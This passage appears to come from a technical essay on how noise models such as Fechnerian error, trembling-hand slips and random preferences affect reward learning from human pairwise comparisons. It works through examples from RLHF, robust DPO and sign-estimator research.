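Even if we rule out defaults, any rewards that put the majority choice first in every pair will still fit, because we can set each multiplier to ℓ(A, B)/(v(A) − v(B)). If people choose A nine times in ten, the log-odds are 2.2. This could mean a reward gap of 0.1 with a multiplier of 22, or a gap of 22 with a multiplier of 0.1. With a free multiplier for each pair, we can learn at most the order of the options from the choices, just as we could if raters never made mistakes. We can use inconsistency to infer the size of reward gaps only if we already know something about how the noise scale varies.

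Low attention also increases the number of comparisons needed to learn which answer is better, even if the level of attention is known. Suppose there is no default and the true gap is either 1 or −1. Xing derives the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which, with at most a 5 percent chance of error. The bound is four comparisons at a multiplier of 1 and 53 at a multiplier of 0.25. For small gaps, the required number grows with 1/β², so halving attention roughly quadruples it. Xing concludes that a few careful comparisons may be more useful than many hasty ones. Another option is to measure something besides the choice, such as how long the rater took.

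### Learning the noise scale

Developers can recover some of the lost information by restricting how the noise scale may vary. One approach links it to the rater. In Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, the log-odds are

k(x) · (r(A) − r(B)),

where x describes the rater and k(x) is their reliability, the inverse of their noise scale. The reliability has a part that the developers fix in advance and a part that they learn from the data. The fixed part is essential. Without it, doubling every rater's reliability and halving every reward gap would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

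Suppose that k(x) = 1 + γx, where x is years of experience and the data determine γ. Fixing the constant at 1 sets the noise scale of a rater with no experience to 1. The rewards are still in units of noise, but specifically the noise of this reference rater. The learned part must also be unable to reproduce the fixed part. If k(x) were 1 + γ₀ + γx, with γ₀ free, the old ambiguity would return. Liu and colleagues apply this model to language models, assuming that the rater's background is unrelated to the texts being compared. Their model can therefore represent careful and careless raters, but not one rater who judges birthday messages well and lease summaries badly.

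The alternative is to give each prompt its own noise scale q, as Sadegh Khorasani, Petrus Mikkola and Matthias Grossglauser do in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Choices alone show only the ratio of the reward gap to q, so they also use ratings of how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, from 1 to 3. They convert each rating into a margin c, a fixed number of reward units, and work with the quantity

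t = (r(A) − r(B) − c)/q.

If the reward gap and q both double, t changes, because c stays the same. The margins can thus provide the missing unit.

They do so only under a condition that Khorasani and colleagues derive. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, and that the reward gaps are 2, 1 and 3. The first two gaps add up to the third, so they cancel when we add the first two values of t and subtract the third. What remains is

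t(A, B) + t(B, C) − t(A, C) = −(c(A, B) + c(B, C) − c(A, C))/q.

If all three margins are 1 and the noise scale is 2, the values of t are 0.5, 0 and 1. The left side is −0.5 and the right side is −1/q, so q must be 2. The reward gaps then follow from the individual values of t.

But suppose the third margin is 2. The values of t are now 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and both sides are zero whatever q is. Reward gaps of 3, 1 and 4 with a noise scale of 4 would give the same values. In general, the margins identify the noise scale if and only if they are not differences between fixed scores for the answers.

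Existing data almost never meet the condition, because most prompts come with only one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues checked the training data they took from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human preferences. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, the condition held for none of the 6,765 prompts from HelpSteer2 and 12 of the 22,756 from HelpSteer3. Even for those 12, meeting the condition means only that the values of t would determine the noise scale, and a few recorded choices do not give those values.

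Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one network to predict a relative scale from features of the prompt, so that data from one prompt can improve the estimates for similar prompts. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter language model, their best method won 65.3 percent of comparisons against ordinary direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. With the same scale for every prompt, the win rate was 56.6 percent. Learning a scale seems useful, although the judge in this test was itself a reward model.

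Despite this success, the network may not have learned how noisy the raters were. It learns from the mismatch between the strength ratings and the predictions of auxiliary language models, and those predictions also contain errors. Khorasani and colleagues prove, for an idealized case, that a prompt whose answers vary more in length can receive a larger scale even when nothing else differs. Adjusting for length removes this effect, but others could remain.

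### Asking how much better

Strength ratings look like the obvious remedy for the whole problem, since they ask about the size of a difference directly. They clearly contain some information. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator's judgment at a time and looking at cases where the remaining annotators all favored the same answer. When those annotators expressed a weak preference on average, the person set aside agreed with them in 96.4 percent of 3,236 judgments. When they expressed a moderate or strong preference, the person agreed in all 3,929. (These figures are so high partly because the test excludes cases where the other annotators disagreed among themselves.)

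The difficulty is knowing what "much better" means to a rater. It could mean that the difference in value is large, or that the difference is easy to see. In the first case, the rating is a threshold in reward units, as in the formula for t above. In the second, the threshold is in units of noise, and the formula becomes

t = (r(A) − r(B))/q − c.

Doubling both the reward gap and the noise scale now leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so researchers cannot estimate the two separately from the ratings, however many pairs the raters compare. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between the two readings, because both predict that strong preferences will be easier to reproduce.

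Raters may also apply the labels differently to different prompts. Someone might call a small improvement to medical advice "much better" but use that label for jokes only when the difference is large. If the thresholds for these labels can shift freely between prompts, a shift in thresholds can account for any apparent change in the noise scale. Strength ratings would be more informative if developers tied them to a common standard, for instance by asking how many extra minutes of waiting a better answer would be worth. That would require assuming, among other things, that a minute matters equally to every rater and on every prompt.

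### Cautious people who look less cautious

Economists encountered a related problem when estimating attitudes to risk. A common approach gives each person a utility function for money, such as

u(z) = z^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω),

where a higher ω means greater aversion to risk. (At ω = 1, the function becomes ln z.) The economist adds a random error of constant scale to the expected utility of each gamble and finds the ω that best explains the person's choices. One would expect a higher ω to make the safer option more likely. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that this can fail.

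In a 2015 version of the paper, Apesteguia and Ballester illustrate the problem with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The alternative is $5 for sure. With logistic errors of scale 1, their formula gives the following results:

| Risk aversion ω | Utility advantage of the sure $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble | Advantage as a share of the utility range |
|---|---|---|---|
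| 0 | −1.90 | 87% | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 44% | 0.90 |

As ω increases, the chance of choosing the gamble falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises. A person with ω = 2 dislikes risk far more than a person with ω = 0.5 but takes the gamble more often. This happens because raising ω also flattens the utility function over these amounts of money. The difference in utility shrinks while the noise stays the same, so an extremely cautious person chooses almost at random.

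Apesteguia and Ballester show that this is a general feature of the two most common families of utility functions. For any pair of gambles in which one is riskier, the predicted chance of choosing the riskier one rises once risk aversion passes a certain level. The same choice frequency can then correspond to two very different levels of risk aversion, and the method cannot assign a high enough ω to very cautious people. In data from 253 people, the standard model estimated ω at 0.66, while a model in which ω varies randomly gave 0.75. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively.

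Wilcox had already identified the source of the trouble. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so a difference in utility has no natural unit that would allow comparisons between people. His solution, *contextual utility*, makes the noise scale proportional to the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the pair. If S and T are the two gambles, the probability of choosing S is

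F(λ · (V(S) − V(T))/(u(best) − u(worst))),

where V is the value of a gamble, λ is the person's precision and F is a curve such as the logistic. Wilcox took the idea from experiments on perception, in which people confused the same musical tones more often when the tones they heard covered a wider range.

Dividing by the range cancels the unit of utility. In the $5 example, the relative advantage of the sure payment now rises steadily with ω (last column of the table), so more cautious people choose it more often. Wilcox proves that the same holds for any two gambles with equal averages over the same three outcomes, if people have equal precision. Apesteguia and Ballester object that the guarantee fails with more than three outcomes.

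Keffert and Schweizer (2024) argue in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that some of the criticism of constant noise may go too far. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, and one of them adds a little risk to the best outcomes only. An extremely cautious person, who thinks almost entirely about the worst case, would be nearly indifferent between them, while a moderately cautious person would more clearly prefer the safer gamble. So it is reasonable for the more cautious person to choose less consistently. This defense does not cover the $5 example, though. A person with ω = 2 values that gamble at only $1.11, so the sure $5 is worth much more to them in money, even though the difference in utility is small.

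Keffert and Schweizer also find that the bias largely disappears when each person has their own noise scale. The individual estimates of risk aversion bunched in a narrow range under a common scale, but with separate scales the estimates mostly agreed with those from other methods.

### From gambles to texts

Apesteguia and Ballester's result does not apply directly to standard reward models, which have no parameter for the rater. The result depends on a parameter that changes a person's ranking of the options and also shrinks the differences between them. The problem could arise in a model that describes each rater by a trait, such as caution about medical advice, but assumes the same noise scale for everyone. If the model's formula compressed the reward gaps of very cautious raters, the model would predict noisy choices from them and could underestimate their caution.

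Contextual utility does not transfer directly either. Economists can calculate a range for gambles because they know the possible prizes, but a text has no list of prizes. The underlying idea is still plausible, because raters have more to weigh when two answers differ in length, tone and content than when they differ in one sentence, and may make larger errors. The noise scale would then vary between pairs even if every rater were fully attentive. To allow for this, developers would need a separate measure of how widely two answers differ, and evidence that errors grow in proportion to it. Otherwise the range is another unknown multiplier that they cannot separate from the reward gap using choices alone.

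## Trembling hand: slips that say nothing about value

A trembling rater makes mistakes as often on pairs that are far apart in value as on close ones, so the mistakes carry no information about the size of the difference. A Fechnerian rater's mistakes do carry some, even if a varying noise scale makes it hard to extract. The Bradley-Terry model still converts the trembling rater's mistakes into reward gaps.

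Suppose a rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst and has a tremble rate of 0.1. Half of the random choices land on the better answer, so the rater chooses correctly 95 percent of the time on each pair. For any pair considered alone, the best-fitting reward gap would be ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. But the gap between A and C must equal the A-B gap plus the B-C gap, so the three can't all be 2.94.

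If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores must reproduce each answer's total wins. A wins as often as C loses, so the two neighboring gaps are equal. Call this gap d. The gap between A and C is then 2d, and since A wins 95 percent of its comparisons with each of the others,

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9.

The solution is d ≈ 2.31, because σ(2.31) is about 0.91 and σ(4.62) is about 0.99. So the fitted model predicts that the rater will get neighboring pairs right 91 percent of the time and the outer pair 99 percent.

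Strength of preference never enters this calculation. The rater might think that A and B are both superb and C is worthless, or that only A is any good, and the scores would be evenly spaced in either case. The spacing does depend on which pairs the developers collect:

| Pairs collected, in equal numbers | Fitted gap, A over B | Fitted gap, B over C |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| A with B, B with C | 2.94 | 2.94 |
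| A with B, A with C | 2.94 | 0 |
| A with C, B with C | 0 | 2.94 |

Even adding an unrelated answer can change the gaps. If the developers add a fourth answer that the rater ranks last, and again collect all pairs equally often, the gap between A and B falls from 2.31 to 1.97.

### Slips on top of misjudgment

Real raters probably misjudge some pairs and slip on others. Suppose that a rater chooses at random with probability ω and otherwise judges with logistic error. If Δ is the true gap in units of noise, the probability of choosing A over B is

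P(A over B) = ω/2 + (1 − ω) · σ(Δ).

This formula is the *tremble likelihood*. However large the gap becomes, the probability never rises above 1 − ω/2. Someone who ignores the trembles and takes the log-odds of the choice frequency as the reward gap will underestimate it. With ω = 0.1, the results are:

| True gap | Better answer chosen, without trembles | Better answer chosen, with trembles | Gap read from the frequency |
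|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.0% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

Small gaps shrink by about a tenth, while a gap of 5 loses nearly half its size and a gap of 10 loses 70 percent. The order stays the same, but a gap five times as large as another appears only 3.2 times as large. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can't correct this, because each gap would need a different constant.

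### A 10 percent chance of a random answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential paper on learning rewards from human comparisons, allowed for trembles. The researchers trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers added up the predicted rewards over each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals, but assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answered uniformly at random, which is the tremble likelihood with ω = 0.1. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of error, however large the difference in reward.

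The allowance matters most when a rater makes an obvious mistake. Suppose the current reward model scores clip A 7 higher than clip B, and the rater chooses B. The ordinary formula gives this choice a probability of about 1 in 1,100, so the fitting procedure pushes hard to reduce the gap. With the allowance, the probability is about 5 percent, and the push is about 60 times weaker. At a gap of 1, where a contrary choice is unsurprising, the allowance weakens the push by only about a sixth.

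Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10 percent figure, and their paper does not show how much the allowance helped. They tested removing several other parts of their method, such as regularization and the averaging of several reward models, but kept the allowance throughout. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of error-free synthetic answers, or slightly worse. They list labeling errors and inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons for the slightly worse results.

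*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines slips and misjudgments separately by simulating the raters. A program with access to the true reward compares the behavior of simulated robots. One version, "Stoc", chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Another, "Mistake", always identifies the better behavior but reports the other one with probability 0.1, which corresponds to a tremble rate of 0.2. Two leading algorithms that fitted rewards with the ordinary formula often performed poorly with either kind of rater. Slips can therefore harm learning, but the experiment doesn't show whether a tremble term would have prevented this.

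### Label smoothing and robust losses

Later work on language models usually describes slips as flipped labels. The *flip rate* ε is the probability that the recorded choice is the opposite of the one the rater would have made without slipping. It is half the tremble rate (ε = ω/2). *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares several ways to allow for such flips in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO derives an answer's reward from how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The same formulas work for a separate reward model.

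Each method assigns a loss to every recorded choice and fits rewards to minimize the average loss. In the table, Δ is the fitted reward gap, meaning the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. The last two columns give the gap each method would learn from unlimited data on a single pair if the tremble rate were 0.1 and the developers knew it.

| Method | Loss for one recorded choice | Learned gap when the truth is 1 | Learned gap when the truth is 5 |
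|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(Δ) | 0.89 | 2.82 |
| Tremble likelihood | −ln[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)] | 1 | 5 |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − ε) ln σ(Δ) − ε ln σ(−Δ) | 0.79 | 2.19 |
| Robust loss | [−(1 − ε) ln σ(Δ) + ε ln σ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2ε) | 1 | 5 |

*Label smoothing* trains the model toward a probability of 1 − ε, instead of 1, for each recorded choice. This prevents infinite reward gaps, because even a unanimous record gives a gap of only ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 when ε is 0.05. Eric Mitchell proposed the DPO version, called conservative DPO, in 2023. Its loss is an upper bound on the loss from the tremble likelihood, but minimizing the bound leads to different rewards. Slips have already shrunk the gaps in the data, and smoothing shrinks them again, as a second round of slips would.

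The robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Suppose the rater's unflipped choice was A. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss when the record says A and L(B) for the loss when it says B. The record says A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)) + ε((1 − ε)L(B) − εL(A))]/(1 − 2ε).

The terms in L(B) cancel, leaving L(A) times ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals L(A). Training on flipped choices is therefore equivalent, on average, to training on clean ones. But Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that the robust method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO on clean data, which is 1.2 times as many at a flip rate of 5 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

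They object that the tremble likelihood is biased, since its average loss differs from the loss on clean choices. But the rewards that minimize its loss still converge to the true ones if the flip rate is right. The tremble likelihood also has an advantage when data are scarce. If a pair has only one recorded choice, its loss levels off as the reward gap in favor of the recorded winner grows, while the robust loss keeps falling without limit. With the robust loss, only similarities between texts and other constraints on the model keep the gap finite.

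### How well the corrections work

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on a language model that continues movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and then flipped 40 percent of the choices at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the robust loss, the same as with clean data, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. In a second experiment, they trained a separate reward model on the flipped choices and used it for reinforcement learning. The robust loss again did best, with 0.94, but label smoothing (0.87) improved on the ordinary method (0.78). Smoothing can therefore help even though it distorts the gaps, perhaps because it makes the model less likely to fit individual wrong labels too closely.

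A newer test is less favorable. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons and gave both corrections the true flip rate. They used a reward model to compare the results with ordinary DPO trained on unflipped choices, so a win rate of 50 percent means the two did equally well.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
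|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust loss | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The robust loss undid part of the damage, and label smoothing made it worse. The last row is Luo and colleagues' own method, which estimates a separate reliability for each comparison and reduces the weight of choices that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. Finding and neutralizing flipped choices explains at most part of this method's success, because it also beat ordinary DPO by 52.8 to 47.2 when nothing had been flipped. A rival method called PLC-DPO did just as well, averaging 54.0 percent, although its corrections fell on flipped comparisons no more often than they would by chance. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has identified anyone's slips.

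Luo and colleagues tested a robust loss, which corrects for a single flip rate, in simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum of features. With random flips, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated weights from 0.63 to 0.41 of the weights' true size. But the angle between the estimated and true weights remained 0.38 radians, so the correction improved the overall scale of the rewards without improving the estimates of the features' relative importance. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle was about 0.59 radians with or without the correction.

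Correcting for slips can also increase the error when there are none. In simulated choices with no flips, the ordinary method had an error of 0.16. The robust loss, which assumed a positive flip rate, had an error of 0.45, and a version of the tremble likelihood that John Copas proposed in 1988 had an error of 0.31.

Most of these tests add flips with a constant probability, as the corrections assume. *PORT* (2026) compares constant flips with flips whose probability depends on the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model, a distinction much like the one between trembles and Fechnerian error. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses flip rates as high as 0.6, which no trembling rater could produce, since even someone who always answers at random is right half the time.

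### Why only clear pairs reveal the tremble rate

All of these corrections need a flip rate, and ordinary comparisons contain very little information about it. Suppose people choose A over B 70.8 percent of the time. A true gap of 1 with a tremble rate of 0.1 would explain this, but so would a gap of 0.89 with no trembles, or a gap of 1.71 with a tremble rate of 0.4.

Combining many close pairs hardly helps. For small gaps, the tremble likelihood is almost a straight line:

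P(A over B) ≈ 1/2 + (1 − ω)Δ/4.

A tremble rate of 0.1 therefore has almost the same effect as making every gap 10 percent smaller, or the noise scale 11 percent larger. We can distinguish the two explanations only on pairs with large gaps, where Fechnerian mistakes are very rare and the remaining mistakes must be slips. The tremble rate is twice the share of wrong answers on these pairs.

Doubling the error rate gives a good estimate of the tremble rate only when the right answer is nearly certain. With ω = 0.1, a rater makes mistakes in 9.3 percent of comparisons when the true gap is 3, so doubling would give an estimate of 0.19, almost twice the true value. At a gap of 7, the same calculation gives 0.102. A dominance pair isn't enough, because a rater can overlook a single misspelled word. A better test would pair a sensible answer with one that is plainly about something else. With 400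 such comparisons, an estimated tremble rate of 0.1 would have a margin of error of about 0.04.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *How Humans Help LLMs*, when they studied how a company could check its raters. In their model, a rater considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin, so the tremble rate is 1 − η. Careful and careless raters produce similar records if most pairs are close calls. On three public data sets with many such pairs, an inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to tell the two apart reliably, even if the inspector knew the true choice probability for every pair. The inspector would need far fewer on a fourth data set, where most preferences were clear.

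Their alternative is to ask each rater some questions twice. If careful raters contradict themselves with probability δ/2, the expected rate of agreement is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This requires no inspector, but the agreement rate determines only the product η(1 − δ). A rater who agrees with their earlier answers 95 percent of the time might be careless on a tenth of the comparisons and perfectly consistent on the rest, or might always be careful and have a δ of 0.1.

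Finding individual slips is harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that if a recorded choice is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knows the true gap will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)). This minimum is 27 percent at a gap of 1 but only 0.7 percent at a gap of 5, because a slip on a close pair looks just like an ordinary misjudgment.

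Developers could measure the tremble rate on clear pairs and use it for all the others, but this assumes the rate is constant. Raters might pay less attention to two long, difficult answers than to an obvious test question, and they might slip less often as they gain experience. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on comparisons set aside from training. If those comparisons come from the same raters, however, the best value may partly reflect disagreement and other departures from the formula.

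### When the minority did not slip

Consider again the 100 raters who compared the two answers about sleep, where 90 always choose the thorough answer and ten always choose the short one. Nobody slips, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2. Suppose the developers nevertheless assume a flip rate of 10 percent. The tremble likelihood and the robust loss both aim for a corrected probability of

(0.9 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.

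The correction treats all ten dissenting votes as slips, so no finite gap is large enough. With an assumed flip rate of 5 percent, the gap would be 2.8. Label smoothing with a flip rate of 10 percent instead shrinks the gap to 1.5. Developers who want to "allow for noise" can therefore either remove the minority's influence or exaggerate it, depending on the loss. The same would happen with a single rater who prefers the short answer in one mood out of ten.

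This confusion arises easily because writers on the subject often treat disagreement as noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces the robust loss by noting that annotators disagree, make mistakes and sometimes flip labels, and it suggests flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2. A flip rate of 0.2 would mean that raters answer at random 40% of the time. That seems high for people trying to do the job, so at least some of this "noise" is probably disagreement or honest misjudgment. *DARC* (2026), which is about disagreement between raters, uses both label smoothing and the robust loss as baselines.

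Choices alone usually can't show whether a rater slipped or has an unusual preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that raters may legitimately prefer different answers, so an unusual choice is not necessarily a mistake. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone do not identify the distribution of their preferences. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

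Disagreement also tends to follow a pattern, unlike random slips. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, imitated one such pattern by flipping choices so that shorter answers appeared better. When they flipped 20 percent or more of the choices, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand noisy labels, predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. Their own method, which gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits only precariously, held up better. The flipped choices were wrong by construction, but the same pattern in human data might come from people who prefer short answers. Giving their choices less weight would then make the reward model a worse record of what the raters wanted.

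## Random preference: reward as a summary of many preferences

On the random-preference account, no choice is a mistake, and how often a rater picks an answer shows only the share of moods that favor it. Raters whose moods differ greatly in strength can therefore leave identical records. Each of these three picks the thorough answer about sleep nine times in ten:

| Rater | Advantage of the thorough answer in nine moods out of ten | Advantage of the short answer in the tenth | Average advantage of the thorough answer |
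|---|---|---|---|
| Equally concerned in every mood | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Almost indifferent in the tenth | 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Desperate in the tenth | 1 | 20 | −1.1 |

The Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2 for all of them. For the desperate rater, it favors the answer with the lower average benefit. That rater's tenth mood may come at three in the morning, when a page of instructions is useless. A Fechnerian rater who split evenly between two answers would value them about equally, but a rater with random preferences could split evenly while having a strong preference each time.

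A person's preferences can also drift over months. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) note in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that people's criteria may change as they gain experience or adopt new goals. A share that was accurate when estimated from last year's comparisons could therefore be wrong today.

### From moods to people

The random-preference formula is the same whether it describes one rater's moods or the members of a crowd, so any result that uses only the choice frequencies for separate pairs holds for both. But a compromise affects them differently, because a rater with conflicting moods loses on some days and gains on others, while some members of a crowd may lose without ever gaining.

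Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US federal aid for low-income students. The developers fit a reward model to the users' comparisons, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the grant may never learn how they could afford college. The hidden context is the user's income, which is not an input to the reward model.

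They also restate in terms of ranks their result about average win rates, which assumes that pairs are sampled uniformly. Within each context, they replace each answer's utility with its percentile rank among all the answers, then average the ranks over contexts. The fitted scores order the answers the same way as these averages. Ranks don't record how much worse one answer is than another. If an answer that leaves out the grant keeps a student from going to college, it still counts only as last in the student's ranking, as it would if the omission were a trivial annoyance.

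The scores do rank answers by average utility if the deviations from that average are independent across answers and have the same distribution, given a mild further condition. Random misjudgments might behave like this, but differences in what people need usually don't. In the college example, nearly all of the variation concerns the answers about the grant.

Even when the majority favors the better answer in every pair, the fitted scores may not rank answers by average utility. The earlier rater ranks three candidates A, B, C in 60 percent of moods, B, C, A in 28 percent and C, B, A in 12 percent. Suppose the rater values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 in the first mood, and in the other two gives 1 to the favorite, 0.5 to the next and 0 to the last. The average utilities are then 6 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.26 for C, and in each pair the rater usually prefers the candidate with the higher average.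 But the fitted scores put B first, because B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A only 60 percent.

### A popular option with a negative average

Preferences can vary and people can misjudge at the same time. Suppose that 70 percent of preferences value an option at +1 compared with the alternative and 30 percent value it at −5, and that each choice also involves a logistic error with a scale of 1. The option is chosen with probability

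0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−5) = 0.7 · 0.731 + 0.3 · 0.007 = 0.514.

The learned reward is ln(0.514/0.486), or +0.055, so training would slightly favor the option even though its mean utility is 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 5 = −0.8. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example of this form to show that the harm has no limit. If the minority valued the option at −100, the mean would be −29.3, but the learned reward would still be +0.047.

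The errors make the learned reward more informative here. Without them, the option would win 70 percent of the time and its reward would be 0.85. But the mild supporters choose against their preference 27 percent of the time and the strong opponents almost never do, which brings the vote close to even. Stronger opposition would hardly change the choices, though, because an opponent at −5 already rejects the option 99.3 percent of the time. The learned reward is positive when supporters make up more than 68 percent of preferences, while the mean is positive only above 83 percent.

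Aouad and colleagues derive a general version of this effect. Suppose each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Let θ be the rater's weights and X the difference in features between two answers, so that the rater chooses the first with probability σ(θ·X). The standard fit looks for a single set of weights θ̂ such that

average of σ(θ̂·X)X = average of σ(θ·X)X,

where the right side averages over raters as well as pairs. If X is normally distributed around zero, a standard identity (Stein's lemma) replaces each side with the covariance of X times the average slope of the function. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), and the result is that θ̂ is proportional to

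the average over raters of w(θ)θ, with w(θ) = the average over pairs of c(1 − c),

where c is the rater's probability of choosing the first answer.

The factor c(1 − c) is half the expected reversal rate, so the standard fit gives raters more weight the more often they would reverse their answers. This may be sensible if their doubts are valuable, but it is an odd way to estimate what people want on average.

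The fit limits the influence of raters with strong preferences but still counts them, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it ignores the most decided raters in the limit. As a rater's preferences get stronger, w(θ) shrinks but θ grows, and under the paper's assumption of normal features their product, the rater's influence, levels off at a positive value. With a single standard normal feature, a rater with θ = 5 has about 1.8 times the influence of a rater with θ = 1, compared with 5 times if the fit averaged their utilities. No rater can have more than about 1.9 times the influence of the rater with θ = 1.

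### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy called the *sign estimator*, which selects scores that agree with as many of the recorded choices as possible. A score agrees with a choice if the chosen answer has the higher score, however small the gap. When each pair can be fitted separately, the answer chosen more often gets the higher score.

The method requires raters' departures from the average utilities to be symmetric, meaning that each departure is as common as an equal departure in the opposite direction. Under this condition, when two answers have the same mean utility, the raters who lean toward one exactly balance those who lean toward the other, so the vote is even. Raising one answer's mean utility relative to the other's makes every rater more likely to choose it. The majority therefore favors the answer with the higher mean, and the scores that match the most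 choices rank the answers correctly. Common economic models in which preferences follow a normal distribution satisfy the symmetry condition.

The 70–30 example is not symmetric. Its mean is −0.8, so the supporters are 1.8 above the mean and the opponents are 4.2 below it. The sign estimator would follow the 51.4 percent majority and favor the option, as the standard fit does. The college example is lopsided in the same way. Symmetry is therefore least plausible when a few people have a great deal at stake, which is also when the problem is most worrying.

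Aouad and colleagues tested their method on a simulated population that did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption. They used GPT-4o-mini to imitate 200 real people from long survey interviews and to estimate how likely each was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. They fitted reward weights for each simulated person to these probabilities, treated the weights as the truth, and generated new choices from them. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63 degrees for the standard fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The estimate disagreed with the true average on about 12 percent of pairs for the standard fit and 8 percent for the sign estimator.

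*The Sign Estimator* also tests a method that sorts raters into groups and fits a separate reward to each. This method beat the standard fit with two groups but got worse with three or five. The sign estimator did better than all of these versions without knowing who had made which choice. The improvement is substantial, but an angle of 41 degrees is still large, and raters imitated by a language model may differ from one another in more regular ways than people do. A 2026 version of the paper adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted choices more accurately than the standard fit. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the method estimates average utility well, because nobody knows the true average in real data.

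The method also has practical drawbacks. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Finding the scores that match the most choices is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues approximate the number of matches with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen during training.

### Why no method can recover the average

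Ranking options by mean utility requires some assumption like symmetry. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when each preference produces error-free choices, no method can always recover this ranking, even with unlimited comparisons. The three raters at the start of this section show why, since their records are the same but their averages rank the options differently.

Judgment errors reveal something about the strength of preferences, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that these errors don't completely solve the problem. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β is the user's precision, the inverse of the noise scale. Each user makes one comparison.

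Suppose β is 5 and one of many possible answers is special. A minority of 2.5 percent of users value the special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.5 percent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the minority picks it 99.3 percent of the time and the majority picks it 48.8 percent of the time. With a slight adjustment to the size of the minority, the overall rate is exactly 50 percent. Comparisons between ordinary answers are also even, because every user is indifferent between them. Since every comparison is even, no method can find the special answer except by luck, although its mean utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

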